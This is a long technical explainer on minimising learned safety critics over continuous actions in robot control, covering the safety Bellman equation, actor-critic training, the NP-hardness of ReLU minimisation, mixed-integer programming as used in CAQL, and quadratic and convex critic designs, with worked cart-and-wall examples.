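# Minimising a learned safety function over continuous actions with actor-critic methods

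## The safety function, the actor and the critic

A learned safety function is a neural network that estimates how much harm may follow if a control system takes a given action in a given situation. Engineers use such functions mostly in robotics and automated driving, where a machine must avoid falling or hitting people and walls, but nobody can write an exact formula for the safe actions. The network learns from recorded experience through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. Both training and using the function require finding the action with the lowest predicted harm. When actions are continuous, so that each one is a list of real numbers, finding that action exactly usually takes too much computation. A common solution is to train a second network, the actor, to output the action directly. The safety function is then called the critic,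 and the two networks together form an actor-critic method.

### States, actions and harm

The state, written s, is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a robot, it contains the joint angles and speeds, and perhaps distance readings to nearby obstacles. The action, written a, is what the controller sets next. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned safety function on a humanoid robot with 29 actuated joints, so each action is a list of 29 target positions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The next state, written s′, is the state the system reaches after taking action a in state s.

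The harm function h(s) is a signed score of the present state alone. A positive value means the state is already unsafe, and larger values mean worse violations. A value of zero or below means the state is not yet unsafe, and more negative values mean a wider safety margin. For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues used the deepest penetration of any point on the robot's 31 links into a region reserved for people. To keep a humanoid balanced, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built the harm function in *λ-Reachability* from the height of the robot's root and the orientation of its body.

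From here on, lower values of the safety function are safer. Much of the literature instead maximises a safety margin that is positive when the system is safe, as Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) do in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. The two conventions differ by a minus sign, so results from papers that maximise a margin appear below with their signs flipped.

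One example is a cart that rolls along a track towards a wall. Its state s consists of its position p and speed v. Position is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, so h(s) = p can serve as a harm function. In this model the wall is a line that the cart can overrun, and the length of the overrun measures how bad the crash is. The action is an acceleration between −1 and +1 metres per second squared, so a cart with speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop at full braking.

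When the cart is two metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, it needs half a metre to stop, which leaves 1.5 metres to spare. At 3 metres per second it needs 4.5 metres, so it will overrun the wall by at least 2.5 metres whatever the controller does. Yet h(s) is −2 in both cases, because it depends only on position. A state is feasible if some sequence of actions from it avoids all unsafe states, so the slow cart is in a feasible state and the fast cart is in an infeasible one, even though it has not hit the wall yet.

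Zhang and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, with a point that must stay between two limits under bounded acceleration. They drew starting positions and speeds at random, all within the limits, and evaluated each method on 4,096 episodes. In 350 of these starts, about one in twelve, a violation was already unavoidable.

### Three kinds of safety function

A useful score therefore has to cover the future as well as the present. Researchers have mainly learned three such scores: a probability of failure, a sum of costs, and a peak value.

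Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a network to predict the probability that a given action will lead to failure. They assume only an on-off label for each state, such as whether the robot has fallen or the hand has dropped the object. A failure k steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later failures count for less. Their system then rejects any action whose predicted risk exceeds a chosen threshold. On-off labels are easy to collect, and the score is easy to interpret. It also suits systems whose motion is partly random. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that under random motion most states carry some chance of a violation, so the expected worst harm is of very little use to a designer with hard constraints, while the probability of a violation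 is still meaningful. However, the on-off label doesn't record how close a state is to failure, so a cart that will stop a centimetre from the wall scores zero, the same as one that will stop ten metres away.

In an older approach, each state has a cost h of zero or more, and the safety function predicts the discounted sum of costs from the current state onward, h(s₀) + γh(s₁) + γ²h(s₂) and so on. This is the usual form in constrained Markov decision processes, where the designer sets a cost budget and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while staying within the budget on average. Ganai and colleagues object mainly that a positive budget permits some violation by construction, and add that choosing the budget takes tuning or prior knowledge of the task. A sum also barely distinguishes many small violations from one large one, since ten steps with an overrun of ten centimetres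 add up to about the same total as one step with an overrun of a metre.

The third score is peak future harm, the largest value of h the system will reach from now on if it acts as safely as it can. For a cart rolling towards the wall, this is p + v²/2, the position where it stops under full braking. The sign of the score shows whether the system can stay safe, and its size shows how narrowly it avoids failure or how bad the crash is. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can avoid failure forever. Its classical methods solve a partial differential equation on a grid of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts their practical limit at about five continuous state variables, because memory and computation grow exponentially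 with the number of variables.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to avoid using a grid. Reinforcement learning had in practice dealt with payoffs that add up over time, such as points in a game, but avoiding collisions depends on the worst moment. They showed that a modified update lets the same learning methods estimate that worst moment instead of a total. They first checked the learned results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, including a jumping half-cheetah. The later work on peak harm by Hsu, Chen, Zhang, Rao and their colleagues builds on that update. From this point, "safety function" means peak harm unless another kind is named.

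### The safety Bellman equation

Let Q(s,a) be the peak harm that follows if the system takes action a in state s and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Let V(s), the safety value, be the minimum of Q(s,a) over all actions, i.e. the least harm achievable from s. Scores at successive moments then obey a rule, known as the safety Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′,a′) }

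In words, the worst harm from here on is the larger of the harm right now and the worst harm from the next state onwards. The inner minimum reflects the assumption that the controller will pick the best possible next action, a′.

Suppose the cart is five metres from the wall, moving towards it at 3 metres per second, and the controller acts once a second. After a second of full braking, the cart is at −2.5 with a speed of 2. It needs two more metres to stop, so it comes to rest at −0.5. So Q(s, full brake) = max{−5, −0.5} = −0.5, which is safe by half a metre. After a second of coasting, the cart is at −2 and still moving at 3, which is the doomed state from before, so Q(s, coast) = max{−5, 2.5} = 2.5. For both actions, the future harm is greater than the present harm of −5, so it determines the score.

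As a recipe for learning, this equation has a flaw. Imagine a network that outputs 100 for every state and every action. The right-hand side becomes max{h(s), 100}, which is 100 again, so the nonsense satisfies the equation perfectly and training has nothing to correct. The missing property is contraction: each application of the update should shrink the gap between any two candidate functions by a fixed factor, so that every starting point leads to the same answer. Akametalu and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtained a contraction by discounting future harm. The version from Fisac and colleagues is now the common one:

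Q(s,a) = (1−γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′,a′) }

The first term is the present harm, with the small weight 1−γ, and the second is the whole right-hand side of the undiscounted equation, with the large weight γ. Hsu and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities. At each step the episode ends with probability 1−γ, in which case only the present harm counts, and continues with probability γ. With γ = 0.99, one update changes the false score of 100 for the cart at −5 to 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 100 = 98.95, and later updates keep lowering it.

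Discounting moves the answer somewhat away from the true peak. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) object in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that Fisac's version inserts discounting ad hoc into the update instead of deriving it from an objective for whole trajectories. One variant of the equation, in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), adds a worst case over outside disturbances, so the controller minimises against the least favourable conditions.

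### Training the critic with an actor

For anything more complicated than the cart, Q is unknown, so a neural network called the safety critic has to approximate it. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues is typical. As the system moves, each transition (the state, the action, the harm and the next state) goes into the replay buffer, a large store of past experience from which training draws random batches. The buffer has to be large because unsafe and nearly unsafe transitions become rare once the system behaves well, and a critic trained only on recent, uneventful transitions would become less accurate about where danger starts.

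For each transition in the batch, the algorithm computes a Bellman target, the number towards which it will train the critic. Here the actor comes in. Written μ, it is a network that maps a state to an action, and its output takes the place of the minimum:

y = (1−γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Q̄(s′, μ(s′)) }

The bar over Q marks the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. Without this copy, every change to the critic would immediately shift the targets it is trained to match. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y, and adjusts the actor to lower the batch average of Q(s, μ(s)), the critic's score for the actor's own action. The target network moves a small step towards the new critic, and the cycle repeats.

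This loop never computes a minimum, so the target is correct only if μ(s′) is the action with the lowest critic value at s′.

### Where the minimum comes in

The minimisation is used most often to compute Bellman targets. Each transition's target involves minimising the safety function over actions at that transition's next state, so one critic update on a batch of 256 transitions requires 256 separate minimisations.

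The running system also needs the minimum to choose its fallback action. A component called a safety filter checks the score of each action the ordinary controller proposes. If the score is too high, the natural choice is to use the action with the lowest score instead. In an infeasible state, that action does the least damage. When a push was too strong for the humanoid of Zhang and colleagues to both keep its balance and stay clear of the protected region, it gave up its balance and fell away from the region. Their controller on the physical robot issued commands 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision.

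A state is feasible exactly when the minimum, V(s), is at or below zero. One action with a true score at or below zero is enough to show that a state is feasible, but showing that it is infeasible requires ruling out every action, since braking may score at or below zero even when coasting scores high.

### How minimising harm differs from maximising reward

A system that maximises reward also has to find the best action at each step, but it takes a maximum where the safety equation takes a minimum. Small errors in choosing that action affect reward and safety differently. If a controller rewarded for speed picks a slightly worse action, it loses a little speed, and later steps can make up the loss because rewards are summed over many steps. Safety depends on peak harm, which later steps cannot undo, and a small error can push that peak across the threshold at zero.

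In the earlier example, the cart is five metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, and full braking scores −0.5. Suppose the actor has learned to brake at only 70 per cent. After a second the cart is 2.35 metres from the wall and moving at 2.3 metres per second, and even full braking from then on takes it about 0.3 metres past the wall. The actor therefore gives the starting state a score of +0.3 instead of the true minimum of −0.5, and a feasible state is labelled infeasible. That score then enters the Bellman targets of the states that lead to this one, so they also look less safe than they are. Srinivasan and colleagues described a related problem with training on data from a mixture of policies, including the random early ones, where a cautious action can look unsafe only because reckless ones followed it.

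*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an emergency-braking vehicle to show how safety depends on the quality of the policy. After 50 training steps, the policy let the vehicle enter a state that broke no constraint but from which a violation was inevitable. After 10,000 steps, with the same vehicle, brakes and obstacle, this problem had basically gone, and the region in which the policy could keep the vehicle safe had grown. Rao and colleagues make the broader point that the states a given policy can keep safe are in general only a part of those that some policy could.

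Errors in the critic do damage in the other direction. Suppose the critic scores coasting at −1 when the true value is 2.5. An actor trained to minimise the score will now choose coasting over full braking, the safety check will allow it, and the cart will hit the wall. A better minimiser would have saved the cart whose actor braked at 70 per cent, but it does not help here because coasting has the lowest score. A weak actor that had never found this wrongly low score might have kept braking.

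## Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Finding the lowest-scoring action is easy for the cart. Its action is a single number, so a program can score a hundred evenly spaced accelerations and keep the one with the lowest score. The humanoid's action is a list of 29 numbers, and its critic is a neural network whose score can rise and fall many times as the action changes. This makes the minimum hard to find even if the critic is perfectly accurate.

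### Enumerating the actions

Trying only ten values for each of the 29 joint targets would give 10²⁹ actions, and a computer that scores a billion actions per second would need about three trillion years to check them all for a single state. Two values per joint would give 2²⁹ actions, about 537 million, which a fast computer could score for one state. But one critic update on 256 transitions would take 137 billion evaluations, and training takes hundreds of thousands of updates. Two values per joint would also leave out every movement between the extremes, including the small corrections that balancing requires.

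### Local minima

A program can avoid the grid by starting from some action and repeatedly following the critic's slope towards a lower score. This leads to the minimum on a convex function, which has the shape of a single bowl, but a neural critic usually isn't convex in the action.

Many critics have hidden units called rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(u) = max{0, u}, where u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output u. The critic's surface therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, with a different combination of units on in each piece. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, show a network with two inputs and five hidden units whose surface over a square has 12 such pieces.

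Two hidden units are enough to create a trap. Take a critic with a single action between −1 and +1:

Q(a) = 0.3 − ReLU(a) − 0.6 ReLU(−a)

The score peaks at 0.3 when a = 0 and falls to −0.7 at a = 1 and −0.3 at a = −1. A search that starts at a = −0.2 and follows the slope down stops at a = −1, because every nearby action scores higher. It returns −0.3 instead of the true minimum, −0.7. In this state the mistake only understates the safety margin. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the score would be −0.2 at a = 1 and 0.2 at a = −1, and the same search would return 0.2 and label a feasible state infeasible.

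### What complexity theory has established

Better search methods escape some of these traps, but probably no method escapes all of them quickly, because the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the size of the network would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for many problems in scheduling, routing and logic for which none is known.

Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019), who trained critics with an exact solver in *CAQL*, attribute the result to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Katz and colleagues considered a slightly different, yes-or-no question: given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, does any input satisfy them all? They claim that this question is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is quick to check.

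The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not z" becomes 1 − z. A clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The outputs of n clauses then add up to n if and only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Since the inputs are continuous, extra units restrict each one to values very close to 0 or 1.

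Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of this proof. One half needed solutions to be quick to check, which requires a limit on their number of digits, but the proof gave no such limit. The other half did not handle values near 0 and 1 correctly as written. They repaired both halves and showed that the question is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

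A critic has one output, and usually the only constraint on its actions is a range for each. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this case is hard even with one hidden layer. For any given region that has an interior, it is coNP-hard to decide whether a network's output stays at or below a threshold throughout the region. (CoNP-hard is the counterpart of NP-hard for questions where one counterexample settles the answer as no.) If the output is negated, this becomes the question of whether every action scores at or above a threshold, which a system has to answer before it can label a state infeasible.

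Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a shorter argument that applies directly to optimising over a box. It uses Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each node i an action aᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the critic be

Q(a) = −(sum over all edges of |aᵢ − aⱼ|)

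This is a ReLU network with two hidden units per edge, since |aᵢ − aⱼ| = ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) + ReLU(aⱼ − aᵢ). If all actions but one are fixed, Q is concave in the remaining action, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. Moving each action in turn to whichever of these gives the lower score therefore never raises the score, and some minimum consists only of zeros and ones. A choice of zeros and ones splits the nodes into two groups, and its score is minus the number of edges between them. For a triangle, the best split separates one node from the other two and cuts two edges, so the minimum is −2. A fast algorithm for minimising every ReLU critic over a box would therefore also solve Max-Cut quickly.

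Soltanalian considered adding a small random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and constant in a network. He proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact method is fast on average over these errors for every starting network. The hard cases are therefore not just rare coincidences among the weights that training would never produce. But the theorem lets an adversary pick the starting network, so it doesn't cover typical trained networks, and experiments are needed to find out how hard a trained critic is to minimise.

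### The critic as a mixed-integer program

Most such experiments use mixed-integer programming as the exact method. A mixed-integer program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for these programs, and a ReLU critic can be written exactly in this form.

For a given state, the entries of s are constants, so only the action varies. Consider one hidden unit with inputs x, weights w and constant b. Let z be its output, and let ζ be a binary variable that equals 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Ryu and colleagues describe the unit by four inequalities:

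- z ≥ w·x + b
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ w·x + b − M⁻(1 − ζ)
- z ≤ M⁺ζ

M⁺ and M⁻ are the largest and smallest values that w·x + b can reach given the ranges of the unit's inputs. When ζ = 1, the limit z ≤ M⁺ always holds, and the other upper limit becomes z ≤ w·x + b. Since z must also be at least w·x + b, the two are equal, and z ≥ 0 then allows only inputs for which the unit is on. When ζ = 0, z must be zero, so z ≥ w·x + b allows only inputs for which the unit is off. The remaining limit becomes w·x + b ≥ M⁻, which is always true.

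The full program contains these four inequalities for every hidden unit and the permitted range of each action. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. The critic's output is a weighted sum of the last layer, so the objective is linear. The solver minimises it and returns the action with the lowest score and a proof, up to a small numerical tolerance, that no action scores lower.

For the two-unit critic, the weighted sums are a and −a. Both lie between −1 and 1, so M⁺ = 1 and M⁻ = −1 for each unit. The program is to minimise 0.3 − z₁ − 0.6z₂ subject to

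- z₁ ≥ a, z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ a + 1 − ζ₁, z₁ ≤ ζ₁
- z₂ ≥ −a, z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ −a + 1 − ζ₂, z₂ ≤ ζ₂

With two binary variables there are four cases:

| ζ₁ | ζ₂ | Actions allowed | Objective | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 − a | −0.7 at a = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 0 | 0.3 + 0.6a | −0.3 at a = −1 |
| 1 | 1 | only 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | only 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The minimum is therefore −0.7, at a = 1. Each case is a linear problem, which is easy to solve, but the number of cases doubles with every hidden unit. Ryu and colleagues used critics with two hidden layers, one of 32 units and one of 16, which gives 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 281 trillion.

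### How solvers avoid checking every case

Many of the on/off patterns never occur. With three actions, each of the 32 units in the first layer switches on or off at a plane, and the 32 planes cut the space of actions into at most 1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 = 5,489 regions. By the same formula, the 16 units in the second layer cut each region into at most 697 pieces, so the surface has at most about 3.8 million pieces. With 17 actions, the limit rises to about 200 trillion, or 70 per cent of all patterns.

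Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units each has on the order of n to the power k × d pieces. They also prove, again under a standard assumption, that no general method does much better than checking the pieces one by one, and that even approximating the maximum within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Their main results don't automatically apply to actions with a limited range, because they allow inputs to take any real value.

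On a particular network, a solver can often do much better than the worst case. It first lets each ζ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear problem whose optimum can't be higher than the true minimum. If the solution isn't a valid action with a matching score, the solver creates two branches, one with a single ζ fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and repeats the process in each. It discards a branch once the branch's lower bound exceeds the score of an action it has already found.

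The values of M⁺ and M⁻ strongly affect how early this happens. In the two-unit example, the relaxed problem gives −0.7 with both binary variables at whole values, so the solver never has to branch. If the limits were +10 and −10, the program would have the same solution, but the relaxed problem would give −7.9, which rules out almost nothing. Fang and Serra therefore recommend making these constants as small as possible without cutting off values that the unit can reach.

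Small constants are harder to get in deep networks. A simple calculation finds the range of each unit by assuming that all its inputs take their worst values at once, then uses one layer's ranges to find the next layer's. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, note that the constants grow exponentially with the number of layers. They compare remedies including solving extra optimisation problems to tighten the ranges, and training the network so that its weights suit the solver better.

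A narrow action range also makes the problem easier. If M⁺ is zero or less, the unit is off for every permitted action, and if M⁻ is zero or more, it is always on. In both cases, the unit needs no binary variable. The size of the range can greatly affect solving time. Katz and colleagues checked a 300-unit network for aircraft collision avoidance using their own solver, which also splits on whether units are on or off. For one input, proving that no change of up to 0.01 in any coordinate would alter the network's recommendation took 6 seconds. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

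### Exact targets in training

*CAQL*, short for continuous action Q-learning, directly tested whether exact optimisation is worth the extra computation during training. Ryu and colleagues trained critics that predict reward, so their solver maximised, but the integer program is the same after a change of sign. They computed the Bellman targets in three ways: with the integer program, with gradient ascent, which follows the critic's slope, and with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples new actions around the best ones so far.

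The tasks were a pendulum with one action and five simulated robots with 3 to 17 actions. To keep the integer programs manageable, the researchers used the small 48-unit critics and cut episodes from 1,000 steps to 200. On the four robots with six or more actions, they also tested only action ranges narrower than the default. As a result, the returns are lower than those usually published for these tasks and cannot be compared with them.

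The table gives the mean final return and its standard deviation for the best settings of each method, with higher values better.

| Task and action range | Integer program | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum ±0.66 | −339.5 ± 158.3 | −342.4 ± 151.6 | −394.6 ± 246.5 |
| Pendulum ±1 | −235.9 ± 122.7 | −237.0 ± 135.5 | −236.1 ± 116.3 |
| Pendulum ±2 | −143.2 ± 161.0 | −145.5 ± 136.1 | −144.5 ± 208.8 |
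| Hopper ±0.25 | 343.2 ± 62.6 | 329.7 ± 59.4 | 276.9 ± 97.4 |
| Hopper ±0.5 | 411.7 ± 115.2 | 341.7 ± 139.9 | 342.9 ± 142.1 |
| Hopper ±1 | 459.8 ± 144.9 | 427.5 ± 151.2 | 417.2 ± 145.4 |
| Walker2D ±0.25 | 276.3 ± 118.5 | 285.6 ± 97.6 | 283.7 ± 104.6 |
| Walker2D ±0.5 | 288.9 ± 118.1 | 295.6 ± 113.9 | 304.7 ± 116.1 |
| HalfCheetah ±0.25 | 394.8 ± 43.8 | 337.4 ± 60.0 | 339.1 ± 137.9 |
| HalfCheetah ±0.5 | 718.6 ± 199.9 | 736.4 ± 122.8 | 686.7 ± 224.1 |
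| Ant ±0.1 | 402.3 ± 27.4 | 406.2 ± 32.6 | 378.2 ± 39.7 |
| Ant ±0.25 | 413.1 ± 60.0 | 443.1 ± 65.6 | 451.4 ± 54.8 |
| Humanoid ±0.1 | 405.7 ± 112.5 | 431.9 ± 244.8 | 397.0 ± 145.7 |
| Humanoid ±0.25 | 460.2 ± 143.2 | 622.8 ± 158.1 | 529.8 ± 179.9 |

The integer program had the highest mean in seven of the 14 rows, including all those for Pendulum and Hopper, but most of the differences are small compared with the standard deviations. The evidence for exact minimisation is stronger when the settings are not tuned. Across 32 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each, the integer program averaged 352 on Hopper ±1, against 252 for gradient ascent and 242 for cross-entropy search, and 341 on HalfCheetah ±0.25, against 234 and 240. So exact targets seem to have made bad runs less common on these tasks.

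The experiment tests exactness only in the targets, because Ryu and colleagues trained an actor network to imitate the solver's choices and, for speed, used it to select actions during both data collection and the final evaluation. The best of the three variants also beat DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three standard actor-critic methods, on 11 of the 14 tasks, although picking the best variant after the fact gives *CAQL* some advantage.

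### The cost of a solve

The table below gives median solve times in milliseconds. The last column is for a version with dynamic tolerance, which the researchers timed on only some of the tasks.

| Task and action range | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy search | Integer program | Integer program, dynamic tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper ±1 | 0.093 | 0.375 | 83.5 | – |
| Walker2D ±0.5 | 0.093 | 0.406 | 105.0 | – |
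| HalfCheetah ±0.5 | 0.093 | 0.296 | 263.5 | 118.5 |
| Ant ±0.25 | 0.109 | 0.343 | 87.6 | 62.0 |
| Humanoid ±0.25 | 0.140 | 0.640 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The integer program took roughly 500 to 2,800 times as long as gradient ascent. Its solve time did not grow with the number of actions. The Humanoid problems, with 17 actions, were faster to solve than the HalfCheetah problems, with 6. Ryu and colleagues found that the networks' weights affected solve time more. Solving was slow early in training and then sped up on every task except Humanoid, and they suspect this is because the networks gradually used fewer connections.

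Early in training, the critic is too inaccurate to justify computing exact targets, so dynamic tolerance lets the solver stop once its answer is provably within a certain distance of the optimum. That distance is proportional to the critic's current average error against its Bellman targets, and it also shrinks as training goes on. Dynamic tolerance cut the median time from 145.7 to 29.1 milliseconds on Humanoid ±0.1 and from 80.7 to 40.3 on Ant ±0.1. Returns rose on four of the five tasks tested, though never by more than one standard deviation.

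The appendix to *CAQL* describes these figures as the average elapsed time for computing the maximum, but does not say whether that is for a single state or a batch of 64. A single state seems more likely, because gradient ascent could hardly run up to 20 steps on 64 states in a tenth of a millisecond. If each of the 500,000 training steps on Ant ±0.25 updates the critic once on a batch of 64, the run needs 32 million maximisations. At 87.6 milliseconds per state, these would take 32 days if run one after another, although the problems in a batch are independent and can run in parallel. If 87.6 milliseconds covers a whole batch, the total is 12 hours.

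If the solve times are for a single state, the method would be too slow in most cases for a robot in operation. The humanoid controller described earlier had 20 milliseconds for each decision, and even the fastest median solve time in these experiments, for a critic with just 48 hidden units, is longer than that. A safety filter also has to wait for its slowest solves, which were allowed up to 60 seconds here.

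Ryu and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of optimisation problems to solve, in tests that used gradient ascent. One technique skips a transition when an easily computed bound shows that its exact target can't matter much. It removed between 3 and 27 per cent of the problems. They describe performance as similar, but the return on Humanoid fell from 703 to 514. Another technique solves the problem only for representative states and extrapolates to their neighbours. They tested two versions of it. When combined with skipping, the coarser version removed 49 per cent of the problems on HalfCheetah and cut the return from 849 to 445.

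### Exact answers from a poor critic

The integer program did worse than both approximate methods on Ant ±0.25 and Humanoid ±0.25, the widest ranges tested for the two robots with the most actions. The gap on Ant is about half a standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. On Humanoid, the integer program's exact targets led to a return of 460, compared with 623 for gradient ascent, a gap of about one standard deviation over ten seeds.

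The authors conjecture that a network with layers of 32 and 16 units is too small to represent the true values in these tasks, where the state alone has 111 numbers for Ant and 376 for Humanoid. An exact solver finds the highest score anywhere in the action range, even where the score is high only because the network fits badly. Gradient ascent often stops before it reaches such a point. With a safety critic, the equivalent error is choosing an action whose harm the critic badly underestimates.

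The results across ranges fit this explanation, since the exact method roughly matched the others on both robots at the narrower range of ±0.1. The evidence from dynamic tolerance is mixed. If exactness were the problem, a looser solver should help most on Humanoid ±0.25, but the return there dropped from 460 to 410. Repeating the comparison with a larger critic would be the decisive test, but the researchers did not run the integer program on one.

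### Later solvers and uses

Integer programs have worked better where decisions are less urgent. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021) uses one in place of the actor to decide how much stock to send to each shop and warehouse in a supply network. A neural network predicts the long-term value of the resulting stock levels, and the program adds the immediate profit, averaged over samples of possible demand. Limits on stock and capacity enter as ordinary constraints, whereas an actor would have to learn them. In networks with up to 20 retailers, the method improved on existing ones by nearly 15 per cent on average. Integer programs suit stock decisions well because an order can wait much longer than a robot's next movement, and the actions are whole numbers under many constraints. The paper also cites earlier work that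 applied the same idea to vehicle routing.

The software has become much easier to use. Fang and Serra list seven packages that automatically translate a trained network into an optimisation model, and many solvers now accept the on/off conditions directly and compute the constants automatically. But the basic trade-off remains: Plate and colleagues measured a conflict between the redundancy that makes networks useful and the computation needed to optimise over them. Fang and Serra, writing in October 2026, still warn that models with embedded networks may become too large or too slow to solve, and their case study favours smaller and sparser networks. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) likewise aims to speed up exact solving by pruning the network first, while *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses gradient-based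 algorithms for large networks.

Ryu and colleagues made a similar choice in 2019. For standard 1,000-step episodes, they used critics with up to 700 hidden units and computed the targets by gradient ascent alone.

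## Finding a low-harm action without an actor

The integer program works on any ReLU critic, but each solve is slow. To avoid both the solver and an actor, a designer can restrict the critic to a form whose minimum is easy to find, or leave it unrestricted and run a quick search that may miss the minimum. Restricting the critic is usually better for training, because every update needs hundreds of minimisations. Search is better when an unrestricted critic already exists, or when no restricted form fits how harm depends on the action.

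### Quadratic critics

The simplest restricted critic is a quadratic function of the action. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, combined this form with deep networks under the name normalised advantage functions (NAF). Their version maximises reward. With the sign flipped, it is

Q(s,a) = V(s) + ½ (a − m(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − m(s))

A network takes the state and outputs the minimum score V(s), the action m(s) that achieves it, and a lower-triangular matrix L(s) with positive diagonal entries. The matrix P(s) = L(s)L(s)ᵀ is then positive definite, so the quadratic term in a − m(s) is zero at a = m(s) and positive for every other action. For the humanoid's 29 actions, the network would output 29 numbers for m, 435 for L and one for V.

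The Bellman target then needs no minimisation at all:

y = (1−γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V̄(s′) }

Here V̄ is the minimum score from the target network.

This can fail when the actions are limited. For the cart that is five metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the exact score after a one-second step is Q(a) = 2.5 + 3.5a + 0.5a², which the critic can represent perfectly because it is quadratic. The minimum is about −3.6, at a = −3.5, but the brakes only reach a = −1, where the score is −0.5. A designer who took V(s) directly from the network would think the cart had a margin of about 3.6 metres when it has half a metre.

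If m(s) falls outside the limits and the action has only one dimension, we can clip m(s) to the nearest permitted action and score that. With several dimensions that affect each other's scores, clipping can miss the lowest permitted point, and finding it requires solving a small quadratic program. The network could instead always keep m(s) within the limits, but it would then fit the cart's score badly, because a quadratic bowl is flat at its lowest point and the cart's true score is still falling steeply at full braking.

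### Convex critics

A convex critic also has a single bowl, but the bowl can be lopsided, and its sides can have any convex shape. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, build such a function by restricting the signs of some weights. Ordinary layers process the state, and a second chain of layers z₁, z₂ and so on processes the action:

zᵢ₊₁ = ReLU( Wᵢ(s) zᵢ + Aᵢ(s) a + bᵢ(s) ), where no entry of Wᵢ(s) is negative

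The last layer leaves out the ReLU so that the score can fall below zero. The score is convex in the action because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying a ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex. The weights Aᵢ(s), which feed the action directly into every layer, can have either sign, and the network can depend on the state in any way. The two-unit critic from the previous section breaks the non-negativity rule because its output weights are −1 and −0.6.

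With this restriction, the integer program no longer needs its binary variables. Raising a hidden unit's output z can never lower the score, so the lowest score can be reached with z equal to the larger of w·x + b and zero. The constraints z ≥ w·x + b and z ≥ 0 are therefore enough, and the problem becomes a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

Amos and colleagues nevertheless consider the linear program impractical and use approximations. Gradient descent cannot get trapped in a false minimum here, but it requires a well-chosen step size and does not show how close it is to the minimum. Their preferred method relies on the fact that a tangent plane to a convex surface never rises above the surface. It scores a few actions and takes the highest of their tangent planes at each point as a lower bound on the critic. It then picks the next action by minimising this bound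 plus a barrier term that keeps actions away from their limits. The method typically stops after five rounds, and comparing the best score with the minimum of the bound shows how much the score could still improve.

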